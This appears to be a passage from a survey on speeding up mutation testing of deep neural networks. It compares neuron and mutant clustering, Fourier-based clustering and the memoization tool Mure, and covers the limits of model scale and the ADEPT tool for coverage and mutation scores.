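Most of the time spent testing post-training mutants goes into running inputs through them. One way to reduce this time is to test only one mutant from each group of similar ones. Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) tried two forms of this approach in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*.

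The first method groups neurons in the same layer that have similar weights and mutates each group at once, so there are fewer mutants to make. On average it cut the time by 69.77%, but the mutation score was 26.84% too high, because changing several neurons together does more damage than changing one and affects the results on more inputs. The average saving mostly reflects the group sizes chosen rather than the method itself. Groups of $s$ neurons leave about $1/s$ of the mutants, so the saving should be about $1 - 1/s$, which averages 71% over the ten sizes tried (1 to 10).

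The second form mutates neurons one at a time, then groups mutants whose changed neurons have similar positions and weights. The tester runs one randomly chosen mutant from each group and assigns its result to the rest of the group. This saved 35.31% of the time with an average error of 1.96%. Single runs can be further off, especially when the groups are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

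Grouping mutants by what they do should be safer than grouping them by where the change is. In *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025) run every mutant on a tiny sample, such as 0.1% of the test set, with at least one input from each class. They treat the values of each model output across this sample as a wave and break it into frequencies. Two mutants count as similar if the strengths of their frequencies are close for every output. The tester then runs the full test set on one mutant from each group.

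This saved 28.38% of the time with an error of 0.72%. Leaving out the Fourier step made the error more than 24 times as large. It is not obvious why frequencies help, because images have no natural order and the frequencies depend on how the sample is ordered.

### Reusing stored computation

If a mutant's first changed layer is the fifth, its first four layers give the same outputs as the original model's on each test image. Mure, the tool in *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (October 2026), computes these outputs once per image, stores them, and starts each mutant at its first changed layer. If $k$ mutants share an unchanged part that takes $c$ units of computation to run, this saves $(k-1)c$ units. With 100 such mutants and 60% of the model's computation in the shared part, the total falls from 100 model runs per image to the equivalent of 0.6 + 100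 × 0.4 = 40.6.

The paper proves that the mutation score stays exactly the same. It compares Mure with Ghanbari and Tavakkol's clustering and with a method that runs only the inputs near the decision boundary. In each pair below, the first number is the time saved and the second is the mutation score error.

| Model and data | Stored computation | Fourier clusters | Boundary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
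| LeNet-5, house numbers | 59%, 0 | 61%, 2.8% | 81%, 1.8% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 65%, 0 | 85%, 2.1% | 96%, 3.6% |
| MobileNetV2, Caltech-101 (objects) | 33%, 0 | 51%, 3.7% | 97%, 10.0% |
| ResNet10, CIFAR-10 | 76%, 0 | 89%, 4.0% | 95%, 3.7% |
| ResNet10, Caltech-101 | 44%, 0 | 79%, 6.1% | 94%, 4.3% |
| Recurrent network, film reviews | 18%, 0 | 57%, 2.3% | 94%, 0.1% |
| Average, with a recurrent network for news | 45%, 0 | 64%, 3.3% | 89%, 5.0% |

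An error of a few percent may be harmless in a rough check, but if two test sets score 0.80 and 0.82, a 5% error in one score can reverse their order. The largest errors were 12.88% for the clusters and 19.13% for the boundary inputs.

Mure saves less when a mutation changes more neurons, because the mutation is then more likely to affect an early layer. On small fully connected networks, it saved 40% to 55% with 1% of neurons changed. With 5% changed, it still saved more than 20% on every model tried. The experiments ran on CPUs, and on GPUs rounding could shift the scores slightly. Mure doesn't help with DeepCrime, because retraining changes the weights in every layer, so there are no unchanged layers to share.

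### How large and how recent the models are

The cost-cutting methods have had little testing on large models. The biggest network in the Mure experiments has about 5 million parameters. TensorMutation has worked only on simple fully connected networks, which excludes even convolutional networks like LeNet-5, a design from 1998. The largest network it has worked on has 0.67 million connections. Ahmed and colleagues left out three networks with 6.9 to 12.7 million connections because training the tool on them required more memory and time than they had.

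Post-training mutation has been used at a larger scale without these techniques. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues applied it to ResNet152, which has nearly 60 million parameters, and to a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

None of the studies here mutates the weights or the training of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Lyons and Ghanbari list transformers as untested, and the Mure paper leaves them to future work. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 1,400 times the size of the largest network in the Mure experiments. Retraining 20 copies of it for each mutant is impractical for nearly everyone, but changing its weights is feasible. Deciding what counts as a kill may be harder, because the usual definitions need a correct label for each input and a question to a language model can have many good answers.

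*Mubric* (2026) mutates a language model's answers and uses the results to guide the writing of rubrics for grading them. The mutants test the grading rather than the set of questions. *Mubric* derives 201 mutation operators from defects in real answers, including 34 that leave something out and 17 that break the logic of an argument.

### One tool for coverage and mutation scores

Even a fast method is of little use if developers can't get it to run. *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers in different industries about testing systems that keep changing. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) cites these interviews for the complaint that tools for judging test sets are hard to adopt. Each tool has its own workflow, few fit into the software developers already use, and some techniques have no public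 code. Kao and colleagues add that much of the existing code depends on broken packages or gets little maintenance.

ADEPT is a single program for Keras models that computes neuron coverage and several variants, both versions of surprise coverage, input distribution coverage, a measure of how well tests cover the decision boundary, and mutation scores. It follows DeepMutation++ for post-training mutants and DeepCrime for pre-training ones. The tester specifies the model, the data and the measure in one command, and the program reports the score and the time it took. It can store neuron outputs and mutants for later runs.

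ADEPT reports the share of all generated mutants that a test set kills, and it includes equivalent mutants in the total. It does not use DeepMutation's class score, which tracked estimated faults more closely in Abbasishahkoo and colleagues' experiments. Kao and colleagues describe how ADEPT works but do not test which of its measures finds faults best, a comparison the program would make much easier to run.

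Storing mutants helps a tester who wants to compare several test sets on one model. After the team retrains the model, the tester has to make new mutants.
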